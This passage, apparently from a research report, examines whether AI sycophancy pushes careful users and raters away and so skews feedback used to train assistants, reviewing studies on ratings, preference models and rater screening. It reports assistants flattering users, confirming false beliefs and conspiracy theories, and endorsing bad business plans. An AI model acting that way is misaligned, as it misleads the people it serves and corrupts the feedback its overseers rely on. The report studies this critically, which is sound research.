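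### Choosing between assistants

People who leave a chatbot can usually switch to another, so it is useful to know which one they would pick. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person then talked briefly with three unlabelled assistants, all built on the same model. One affirmed the person's views, one challenged them, and one stayed neutral.

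A majority (54.6 per cent) most wanted to continue with the sycophantic assistant. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that it was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they cited useful advice as their reason.

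The reasons fit the idea that people who want their views tested prefer a different assistant from people who want to feel understood. However, a first choice among three free options is weak evidence about who would quit. If a company offered only the sycophantic assistant, the 227 people who chose another one would seem the most likely to leave, but many of them might have been content to use it.

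The same researchers ran a three-week experiment that comes closer to testing whether users leave. They randomly assigned 1,400 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a group that used none. People with an assistant had 12 sessions on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical support could do harm, so if flattery puts careful people off, it should have done so here.

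In the three groups with an assistant, 15.7 per cent of people did not complete all the sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between groups ($p = 0.36$). That counts against the idea that flattery drives out large numbers of people. However, participants received a $10 bonus for finishing, on top of their ordinary pay, so they had a financial reason to stay that subscribers irritated by an assistant don't have, since subscribers save money by quitting.

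Each group had only about 350 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of four or five points. Even if equal numbers dropped out, the sycophantic assistant could have lost its critics while the challenging one lost people who wanted support. In their analysis, Ibrahim and colleagues assumed that the missing answers were missing at random after accounting for the answers they had. This standard assumption would fail if people left because of opinions they never reported.

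### When accuracy annoys people

Accurate answers might also drive users away, though not the same users as sycophancy would. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of one model: one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one with no special instructions, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic.

In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 per cent. Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, each with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version an average of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one.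 For respectfulness, they rated it 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version.

Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people minded the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. Either way, a company that shipped the accuracy-first version might lose people who wanted agreement, which would leave it with a more careful pool of judges. This is the opposite of a drift toward less critical judges, and the previous section's models allow it too.

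People rated the accuracy-first version lower but talked to it for just as long. They averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion, against 3.38 for the ordinary version, and the differences between versions were not significant. The researchers capped each discussion at seven exchanges, so this is a limited test of engagement. Still, it suggests that people who rate an assistant poorly don't necessarily leave it.

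Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found something similar with 1,510 people, who each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions and to one instructed to be more sycophantic before others. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic one.

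People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this result was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, but they are some evidence that users don't always prefer more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best.

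They also sent their experiment's opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024. If the loop were strong and nobody had countered it, sycophancy should have risen. But developers have been trying to reduce sycophancy, so the lack of a trend could also mean that their efforts roughly offset the loop.

### Does everyone like flattery?

For sycophancy to narrow the judge pool, it has to put some people off more than others. The most direct evidence against this is in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or an unsycophantic assistant. Stated willingness to use the assistant again was 13 per cent higher in the sycophantic group. The difference was also 13 per cent in a separate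 experiment, in which 804 people read an assistant's reply to an imaginary conflict.

The researchers measured participants' age, gender, race, personality, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and use of AI, and none of these significantly changed the size of the preference. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that neither an agreeable personality nor earlier trust in AI advice altered the main effects of sycophancy in their three-week experiment. If flattery pleases everyone about equally, it is no more likely to drive out critics than other users, so the first step in the loop would not occur.

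This is a serious objection, but the list of traits leaves out the one that matters most here, which is whether a person's approval depends on the answer being right. A careful person can be agreeable or disagreeable, and can use AI every day or once a month. Showing that a preference differs between kinds of people also takes a much larger sample than showing that it exists, so "no significant difference" doesn't rule out differences of some size.

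The live experiment also compared the sycophantic assistant with a harsh one, which was instructed to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Someone who prefers an assistant that takes their side over one that condemns them isn't necessarily credulous. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues offers a better comparison because it included a neutral assistant, and nearly half its participants preferred something other than the sycophantic version.

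*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version later published in *Science*, added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. This time some differences between people did emerge. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on the judgement of people who saw the adviser as objective, and of people with positive attitudes to AI. This is evidence about whose judgement sycophancy affects, not about who enjoys it or keeps using the product.

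### People who catch mistakes

Other experiments come much closer to measuring carefulness. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and, in most conditions, a chatbot they could choose to use. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender."

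In the first experiment, people got about 46 per cent of the puzzles right when working alone and 71 per cent right when they had access to a chatbot that gave the right answer, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 31 per cent.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait psychologists call need for cognition) and people with high fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were more likely to reject them. Cheng and colleagues did not measure need for cognition or fluid intelligence in their experiments, so a taste for flattery could still vary with either one.

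Many people who accept a wrong AI answer could evidently catch it if they had more reason to try. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done raised the rate at which they overruled a faulty chatbot from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, according to Shimabukuro (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance. The "two broad categories" of people described in Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026), those who check and those who defer, should therefore not be taken as fixed kinds of user.

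Careful judges may also be underrepresented even if none of them leave, because they may use the assistant less. When solving the puzzles, people with high fluid intelligence were less likely to ask the chatbot for help, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. Shimabukuro reports the same of people with high need for cognition. If careful people hold half as many conversations as others and rate the same share of them, they supply half as many ratings per person. That would bias the feedback, but it would create a loop only if bad answers made careful people use the assistant even less.

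Conlon and Schwardmann found what seems to be evidence to the contrary. People with opposite inclinations ended up closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot than those who had no chatbot, and the effect was larger among people who used AI tools at least weekly. The researchers think experienced users know to expect flattery and discount it. If so, the people who use AI most are among the harder users to fool.

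Another possible explanation is that frequent users give more weight to whatever a chatbot tells them. On balance, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination, so anyone who gave it more weight would have moved further. Frequent users also found the conversations more useful than other participants did. The result therefore doesn't show whether the people who keep using AI products are more careful or more credulous.

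### Noticing flattery without leaving

Sycophancy can drive people away only if something about the answers bothers them, and many people seem not to notice the sycophancy. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant were about as likely to call it objective or fair as the other group was to call theirs so. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three other experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

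*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes how some users notice sycophancy, based on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Some users became suspicious because every reply opened with praise. Others tested the assistant by proposing an idea they knew was bad, asking the same question with a different slant, or giving the same prompt to a rival assistant.

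Many of these users wrote standing instructions telling the assistant to challenge them, and about 8 per cent of the discussions concerned such prompts or instructions. One user had learned to skim past the compliments to the useful part of the answer. Some switched to another company's assistant. Others kept using ChatGPT for practical tasks but stopped consulting it about personal matters.

Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice doesn't cover everything critical users do. A user who skims past the praise neither leaves nor complains, so the company learns nothing from it. A user who writes standing instructions asking for criticism gets different answers from other users, so a later thumbs up may be approval of an assistant that criticises. If the company pools that rating with the others, it may mistake it for approval of the ordinary version.

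Comments that the study attributes to one person, User 6606, describe several of these responses. This user relied on ChatGPT for a startup and tested it with weak business ideas, and it endorsed all of them. The user also describes configuring it with instructions to push back, with some success, and switching to Grok, a rival assistant. The quotations are undated, so the instructions may have come before or after the switch. The case is much like Ruth's, except that User 6606 told other people about the problem.

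These reports show that some users leave over flattery, but they can't show how common this is. Noshin and colleagues estimated how often each theme appeared by searching for sets of words, and their figures describe a forum, not ChatGPT's users in general. People who quit without comment would be missing from both the forum and ChatGPT's ratings. About 10 per cent of the forum discussions expressed positive feelings towards sycophancy or related behaviour, roughly as many as expressed serious concern, and some users said the assistant's support had helped them through trauma or isolation.

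Conlon and Schwardmann offer a theoretical reason why people who notice might stay. In their model, an assistant has some information about the best choice but slants its advice towards what the user already thinks. Suppose it adds ten points to the mark it gives every business plan. A user who knows this treats a mark of 80 as 70, while a naive user takes it at face value. The informed user still gets all the information in the mark, and the slant does them no harm as long as it is no larger than they expect.

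The results partly fit this account. Although the ordinary chatbot flattered people, talking to it brought those with opposite inclinations closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of that effect disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot, which presumably flattered people more than they were used to.

A user who can discount the flattery has little reason to leave or complain. Ruth might have ignored the praise, found a useful point about delivery costs, and clicked thumbs up for that. The company would have kept a careful user and still recorded approval for a flattering answer. But the model depends on users knowing roughly how large the slant is, and on the answer containing some information besides praise. If the assistant had offered only praise, discounting it would not have helped Ruth.

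### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested directly whether flattery drives careful users away faster than credulous ones. Xiu and colleagues observed users actually leaving but did not measure how critical those users were. Shaw and Nave measured people's resistance to wrong answers but did not track who kept using an assistant.

A proper test would start by measuring how careful participants were before they tried the assistant. They would judge right and wrong answers to the kinds of question they normally ask, and researchers would score how reliably they approved the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant a flattering or a plain version of the same assistant for several months. Participants could use it as much or as little as they wanted, would not be paid to continue, and could use other assistants.

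The result of interest is whether flattery increases leaving more among careful users than among credulous ones. If $L$ is the share of a group that leaves, it is

$$D = (L_{\text{careful, flattering}} - L_{\text{careful, plain}}) - (L_{\text{credulous, flattering}} - L_{\text{credulous, plain}}).$$

The researchers would need to subtract the rates for the plain version because careful people may be quicker to abandon any assistant. If flattery drove away ten extra people in every hundred from both groups, the product would lose customers, but $D$ would be zero because flattery would not have had a greater effect on careful people. The researchers would also need to calculate $D$ separately for each topic, because people can stop asking for advice without leaving the product.

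If about a fifth of participants left, the experiment would need roughly 8,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a $D$ of five percentage points. Two groups the size of those in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, each split into careful and credulous halves, could reliably detect only a $D$ of about 17 points or more.

That is a lot of people for a university to recruit, but large AI companies already give different versions to different users at random and track who returns. They would have to add the test of carefulness, and either give it well in advance or mix it in with ordinary rating tasks, because a test full of wrong answers could make credulous users more careful for a while.

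It would also help to ask the people who left to rate the last few answers they received. If their ratings were similar to those of the people who stayed, their departure would have done little to distort the feedback, whatever the value of $D$.

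## Who presses thumbs up or thumbs down, and what do they reward?

Most people who keep using an assistant never rate it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who sent about 36,000 messages to a coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. Every reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers rated only about 200 replies, or 0.6 per cent. That is roughly one rating for every two developers over the whole period.

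Users of an older Meta chatbot rated messages more often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports thumbs up on 2.6 per cent of the bot's messages and thumbs down on 2.2 per cent. Still, only 31 per cent of users rated anything.

Researchers know little about how people who rate AI answers differ from everyone else. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 people who had sent feedback on ChatGPT. About 63 per cent were men, and more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34. But the researchers recruited through AI forums, social media and a paid survey site, and had no comparison group of users who never rate, so the figures may only reflect where they recruited.

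Cooper and Zafiroglu's analysis of the buttons is more useful. They argue that ChatGPT's design encourages quick, individual verdicts on the model's performance and discourages discussion among users. A thumbs down on the meal-delivery plan would have recorded that Ruth disliked the answer, but not that the plan lost money, unless she also typed an explanation. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people struggle to give chatbots useful feedback, likewise describes thumbs and short comments as sparse, noisy and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer.

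### Do unhappy users rate more often?

Annoyed users may click more often than contented ones, and users who have left don't click at all. A developer who sees 70 per cent thumbs up therefore can't tell from that number alone whether the true approval rate is higher or lower.

The Meta data allow a rough check on whether users rate bad answers more often, because the researchers paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages that users had left unrated. The crowdworkers considered 82.5 per cent of those messages good, whereas only 54 per cent of users' ratings were thumbs up. If every thumbs up marked a good message and every thumbs down a bad one, users rated about 3 per cent of the good messages and 12 per cent of the bad ones.

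This estimate is crude, since crowdworkers and users can disagree about what is good. Still, it supports the assumption in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that bad answers draw more ratings than good ones. By the same estimate, nearly nine in ten bad messages drew no rating, so a developer can't treat a missing rating as approval.

The survey formula of Xiu and colleagues can be extended to cover both biases by adding $k$, which is how many times likelier a dissatisfied user is to rate than a satisfied one. Let $s$ again be the true share of satisfied users, counting those who have left, and let $m$ be the share of dissatisfied users who have left. If satisfied users all stay, the share of ratings that are thumbs up is

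$$u = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,k\,(1-m)}.$$

If a product satisfies 70 per cent of its users, and dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate its answers, 54 per cent of ratings are thumbs up. If half the dissatisfied users leave, the figure rises to 70 per cent, which coincidentally matches the original satisfaction rate. If three quarters of them leave, it reaches 82 per cent, a rise of 28 points with no change in the answers.

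Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of what developers typed after each reply. About 7 per cent of all messages were negative and 1 per cent positive, so they detected opinions this way about 13 times as often as through the thumbs buttons. Developers who were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next, which is some evidence that critical users leave. However, the correlation was only 0.15, and developers stop using a tool for many reasons.

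The study may also have missed the people who quit soonest. Nam and colleagues included only people who had made more than ten requests, a cut-off they based on median usage, so anyone who gave up after two requests was left out.

Reading opinions from text also has problems. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand and agreed well about their tone, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Judging whether a conversation went well is harder. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about a large study of ChatGPT messages, reports that human annotators in that study scored only 0.13 for interaction quality.

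### Half a million rated conversations

The most detailed evidence on what users reward comes from Sharma and colleagues, who sampled 563,612 Claude conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. They looked for three risks. The assistant might leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming an unfounded suspicion that a neighbour is spying on them. It might replace the user's moral judgement with its own, as when someone asks whether they are a good person and accepts the verdict. Or it might take over a personal decision, as when it writes a message to the user's partner, which the user sends word for word.

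The researchers called these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person went on to think or do. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another graded each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

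Overall, 79.8 per cent of ratings were thumbs up. The rate was higher in conversations graded moderate or severe for any of the three risks, and this pattern was consistent across topics. Dan's thumbs up for the praise of his business plan would fit this pattern.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval fell well below average when users had adopted the assistant's value judgements or acted on its scripts, but stayed above average when they had come to believe something false. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

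Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified harm. For value judgements and actions, the evidence was often that the user expressed regret, for example by writing that they should have trusted their own intuition. People who say they regret following advice unsurprisingly rate it poorly. For false beliefs, the evidence was often that the user had acted on the belief, which people do while they still hold it.

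Even so, the result matters for how to interpret a thumbs up, because people can't mark an answer down for being false until they know it is false, which may be long after the conversation ends. Dan may learn next year that he loses money on every delivery, but his thumbs up will still be in the company's records.

### Were these users judging the answers?

The ratings apply to whole conversations. Someone who exchanges forty messages with Claude about a divorce may click thumbs up because Claude explained a legal form clearly. If Claude also called the husband a narcissist, the analysis would still count that click as approval of the whole conversation.

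The users also never saw a more careful reply to the same message, so their ratings can't show that they preferred the risky one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if users had noticed and disliked the risky behaviour, their ratings should have been lower.

That argument is reasonable, but people who ask an assistant for moral verdicts or send its messages unedited may be generous raters in general. They might have given a thumbs up to a frank answer too, in which case the high approval would reflect who was rating rather than any added approval for risky answers. Researchers could test this by comparing ratings that the same person gave to different conversations, but Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation.

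A developer who trained on these ratings would reward risky conversations more often than others, whether users prefer the risky answers or are just generous raters. Asking users to choose between two answers would remove much of the problem if they are generous raters, but it wouldn't help if they prefer the risky answers.

### A change in the answers or a change in the raters?

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk grew over the period and rose sharply around June 2025, but it stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time. Sharma and colleagues doubt that the release fully explains the increase, because the share rose over several months rather than all at once.

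A change in topics can't fully explain why risky conversations became more common among those that people rated. Software development did make up a falling share of the rated conversations, while personal topics grew, but risky conversations also became more common within the riskiest topics.

Another possibility is that ordinary complaints fell as models improved. Suppose that in one month users rate 1,000 conversations because of broken code or wrong facts and 100 because of personal advice. If improvements halve the first group, personal advice rises from 9 to 17 per cent of the feedback, even though users ask for it no more often. The same shift could happen within a topic, for example if Claude made fewer factual errors about medicine.

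The researchers also suggest that users became more comfortable discussing personal troubles, or that more vulnerable people began giving feedback. They raise the possibility of a loop in which new models alter the audience by "changing which users engage with Claude, which users provide feedback", and how users behave. This is close to the loop this report examines, and the researchers work at a developer and have access to its records. But they offer it as one of several possible explanations and present no evidence that distinguishes it from the others.

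Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, a change in what people ask or in who rates is a more likely cause than the models becoming more flattering. Such a change would affect the grades on its own, because the grading scheme partly measures the user's behaviour. For example, someone who regularly asks Claude to settle moral questions can raise a conversation's grade even if Claude is no more flattering than before.

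Ratings became more favourable over the same months. Thumbs up made up 75.7 per cent of the sample in October 2024, dipped to 72.8 per cent in December, and reached 83.6 per cent in November 2025. The risky conversations can explain only a little of the rise. Even if they had grown from nothing to a tenth of the sample and all earned a thumbs up, they would have raised the thumbs-up share by about 2.4 points.

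Either better answers or the loss of critics could explain the rest. The sample contained 32 thumbs down for every 100 thumbs up in October 2024 and about 20 by November 2025. If the quality of the answers had stayed the same, the whole change could have come from dissatisfied users becoming about 40 per cent less likely to rate, relative to satisfied ones, because they had either left or stopped bothering.

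The total number of ratings each month might help to tell these apart. If thumbs down fell sharply while thumbs up held steady, that would at least show where the change came from. But Sharma and colleagues sampled almost exactly 42,857 conversations from each full month, so their figures don't show whether the total amount of feedback grew or shrank.

The researchers also tested whether users prefer risky conversations by checking whether a topic became more popular in the months when it carried more risk. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. Neither is strong evidence of what users prefer, because risk rose in most topics over the 14 months. A topic that was growing for any reason would therefore show a strong positive correlation, and a shrinking topic would show a negative one. The researchers add that the pattern could appear even if users disliked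 the risky behaviour in every topic, provided they disliked it less in some topics than in others.

### A preference model that was indifferent

Users' preference for risky answers affects a model only if it influences the model's training. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also rewarded such risky answers.

The researchers began with 3,600 invented conversations, each ending at a point where the assistant could easily overstep, and kept the 360 that most reliably led a model to overstep. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The preference model picked the answer it rated highest from a small batch, then from larger and larger batches. If it had favoured risky answers, its picks should have become riskier as the batches grew.

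The rate of risky answers stayed close to where it started. For comparison, the researchers also simulated one preference model that picked a risky answer whenever it could and another that always avoided them.

This is somewhat reassuring, because the preference model did not reproduce the tilt in the thumbs ratings. But it did not correct the problem either, and a flat average can hide strong preferences in both directions. The test also can't show how a preference model trained on thumbs alone would behave.

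The prompts were artificial, and some of the "risky" answers look harmless. In one example, an exhausted user with a report deadline, a pile of laundry and no lunch asks the assistant to decide what to do first. One answer tells them to eat, rest briefly and then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating and then returning to the report, but asks the user what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first answer at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. Many careful people would also prefer the first. The researchers concede that their grader sometimes graded answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best."

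Other prompts encouraged the assistant to confirm false claims, such as conspiracy theories, which is closer to praising a plan that loses money. But the main result combines all three risks, so it doesn't show how the preference model scored pleasant falsehoods in particular.

### What complaints contain

People give assistants far more feedback in conversation than through the buttons. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled just over 100 conversations from two public collections. WildChat gave people free access to a chatbot in exchange for their conversation logs, and LMSYS came from a website where visitors compare anonymous models. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages from users contained feedback on the previous answer, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

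Liu and colleagues defined "negative" feedback broadly, counting users who rephrased a request or asked for a missing label on a chart. Much of it therefore came from people who were continuing their work. Users rarely gave outright praise.

Praise was also an unreliable sign of quality. In the LMSYS data, the requests that led to praise were on average the worst written. Many were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and users praised it for complying. Requests that led to praise were only slightly more toxic than others, but a developer who trained the model to seek praise would be rewarding some of the answers it most wanted to prevent.

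Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers users had objected to, taking the objections into account, and trained on the rewritten answers. This helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

Their comparison of the rewritten answers suggests that complaints are hard to use partly because a judge that can't see the complaint is less likely to prefer an answer that addresses it. A reward model compared answers that a strong model had written using the complaint with fresh answers the same model had written without it. On the LMSYS data, it preferred the answers that used the complaint 48 per cent of the time when it could see the complaint, and 19 per cent when it could not.

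Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that this is the main problem, and that complaints are more valuable than they appear. They planted mistakes in good answers to 500 difficult questions. In one illustration, a command to delete inactive accounts becomes a command to delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user complaint.

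The larger model repaired 95.6 per cent of the mistakes when it had the complaint and 86.3 per cent when it did not. The smaller model repaired 77.9 per cent with the complaint and 42.7 per cent without it. With 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the larger model's success rate rose from 70 to 89 per cent and the smaller model's from 26 to 53 per cent.

The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which answer was better. For the real complaints, the judge chose the answer that fixed the problem in 34 per cent of the larger model's cases and 54 per cent of the smaller one's.

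The results from real conversations need caution because "fixed" there meant that an AI thought the new answer had dealt with the complaint. This favours the answer whose writer had seen the complaint, even if the user was mistaken. The researchers checked these verdicts by hand and found poor agreement, 0.24 on the scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted mistakes, where the right answer was known. The judge also did better on the planted mistakes, but still failed to choose the repaired answer in 45 per cent of the larger model's cases.

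These findings qualify the idea that AI judges protect a developer from losing its critics. AI judges remain available when critical users cancel their subscriptions, but they may miss the same faults as the model they are judging. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having the larger model judge the smaller one's repairs. The larger model chose correctly 87.7 per cent of the time on mistakes it could repair unaided, but 72.2 per cent on those it could repair only with a complaint, where a critic is most useful.

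A developer still has to decide which complaints should change the model for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded praise and used another model to sort the complaints. It classified 47.9 per cent as applicable to anyone asking the same question and the rest as personal wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Complaints about flattery could easily be misclassified as personal. If a user writes "stop telling me my ideas are brilliant", a filter might record a preference about tone, even though the user has noticed that the assistant says the same to everybody.

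## Who are the paid raters and volunteer voters, and does it matter?

Developers can also get judgements from people who aren't their customers, by paying raters to compare answers or by using votes from volunteers on a public website such as Chatbot Arena. Cancelled subscriptions don't remove people from either group, but both groups are still selected, because companies choose which raters to hire and keep, and volunteers choose whether to vote.

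### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

The fullest public account of how raters are hired is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank several answers to the same request, and write their own replies to delicate requests. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers compared the candidates' flags and rankings with their own, used 75 per cent agreement as a rough cut-off, and made the final choice subjectively.

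Casper and colleagues call this "a clear selection effect" while discussing evidence that ChatGPT became more politically biased after RLHF, though they say the cause of that bias is unclear. Selecting for agreement isn't necessarily bad, because if the researchers check answers closely, people who agree with them are probably careful too. But 75 per cent is a demanding standard. In an earlier project on summarising text, researchers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. If the screening comparisons were as hard to judge, a typical researcher might have failed the test.

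The InstructGPT paper also contains some evidence that the screening made little difference. OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened raters, and both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3. OpenAI also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of its raters and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the remaining raters' choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the raters whose choices were used in training.

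These results suggest that one rater can often replace another. However, they are averages over every kind of request, and InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that almost anyone would have noticed. Raters could differ greatly in how they judge flattery or a well-hidden error without changing either figure much.

The instructions raters receive can matter as much as who is hired. While collecting training data, OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A careful rater following the training instructions might have spotted a false claim and still chosen the answer that contained it.

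Public accounts of current practice are much less detailed. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors. The developer and the vendor agree on long written instructions, use the first weekly batches to calibrate the work, and expect to throw out more of those batches than of later ones. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it.

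*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found nothing in Google's reports on its early Gemini models about how the company screened raters or whether it filtered their judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) found that developers select and check raters in very different ways, and often give partial reasons for their choices or none. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many raters a typical company rejects, or how much it pays the ones it keeps and how long they stay.

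### How an agreement check can remove the rater who was right

Companies that hire raters need a way to find the careless ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes two standard checks. One measures how often raters agree with each other about the same example, and the other measures how often they agree with an expert. The same rater can pass one check and fail the other.

Suppose Ruth, Dan and a third person, Lee, take jobs as raters and compare the same 20 pairs of answers. In 14 pairs the better answer is obvious, and everyone picks it. In the other six, one answer is pleasant and well written but contains a serious error, like the praise for the meal-delivery plan. Ruth catches the error every time and picks the other answer, while Dan and Lee pick the pleasant one.

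| Rater | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with an expert who checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 14 of 20 (70%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Dan | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Lee | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

With a cut-off of 75 per cent, the expert check removes Dan and Lee, and the majority check removes Ruth. Removing Ruth raises the average agreement between raters from 80 to 100 per cent, which makes the data look cleaner. But the majority is still wrong about the same six pairs, and Ruth's disagreement is no longer there to show which pairs to recheck.

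A majority check weakens the protection that paid raters offer against the loop, because Ruth's score depends on how many errors her colleagues miss. If Dan and Lee had misjudged only two pairs from an earlier model, Ruth would have agreed with them 90 per cent of the time and kept her job. With a newer model whose errors are harder to spot, she is dismissed even though her work is just as good. Even a panel that the developer consults about every new version could lose its best critics this way.

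Raters who disagree with all the others are often wrong, and a company that never removed anyone would keep people who click at random. How much removing raters changes the results depends on the task. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined ratings of how harmful various prompts were and found that removing the raters with the most inconsistent judgements reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts.

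That is a large effect for a routine-looking clean-up, but it made the pool stricter, the opposite of what happened in Ruth's example, because the remaining raters saw more harm on average. Inconsistency is also different from disagreement with the majority, since Ruth was perfectly consistent. The same paper found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't easily screen out inconsistent people in advance. It is still unknown whether removing them produces a better reward model.

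Some projects remove disputed examples but keep the raters. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which built a dataset for training reward models, had a small group of PhD students compare answers and discarded 15 per cent of the samples because the students could not reach a consensus. In the example, this rule would discard the six disputed pairs and keep Ruth. The model would no longer learn to prefer the pleasant errors, but it wouldn't learn to avoid them either.

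### What it costs to check

No published study appears to have tested whether careful raters quit, or lose their jobs, more often than careless ones. They plausibly might, since companies often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners, as Casper and colleagues point out. At 50 cents per comparison, a rater who spends one minute on each earns $30 an hour, while one who spends four minutes checking the facts earns $7.50.

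A careful rater in that position might leave, or might stay and stop checking. If they stayed, the company would lose their careful judgements without any change in its turnover figures. More persuasive errors take longer to catch, so they would widen the gap in hourly pay. Raters on the InstructGPT project mostly said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, but only 19 answered the survey, and the unhappiest may not have responded.

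One advantage of paid raters over customers is that they usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they have less reason to enjoy the flattery. A stranger who reads the praise for Dan's business plan has no personal stake in the plan. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. A stranger has to guess what the user wanted, though, and one who knew nothing about Dan's costs might find the praise reasonable.

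### Misleading the same raters

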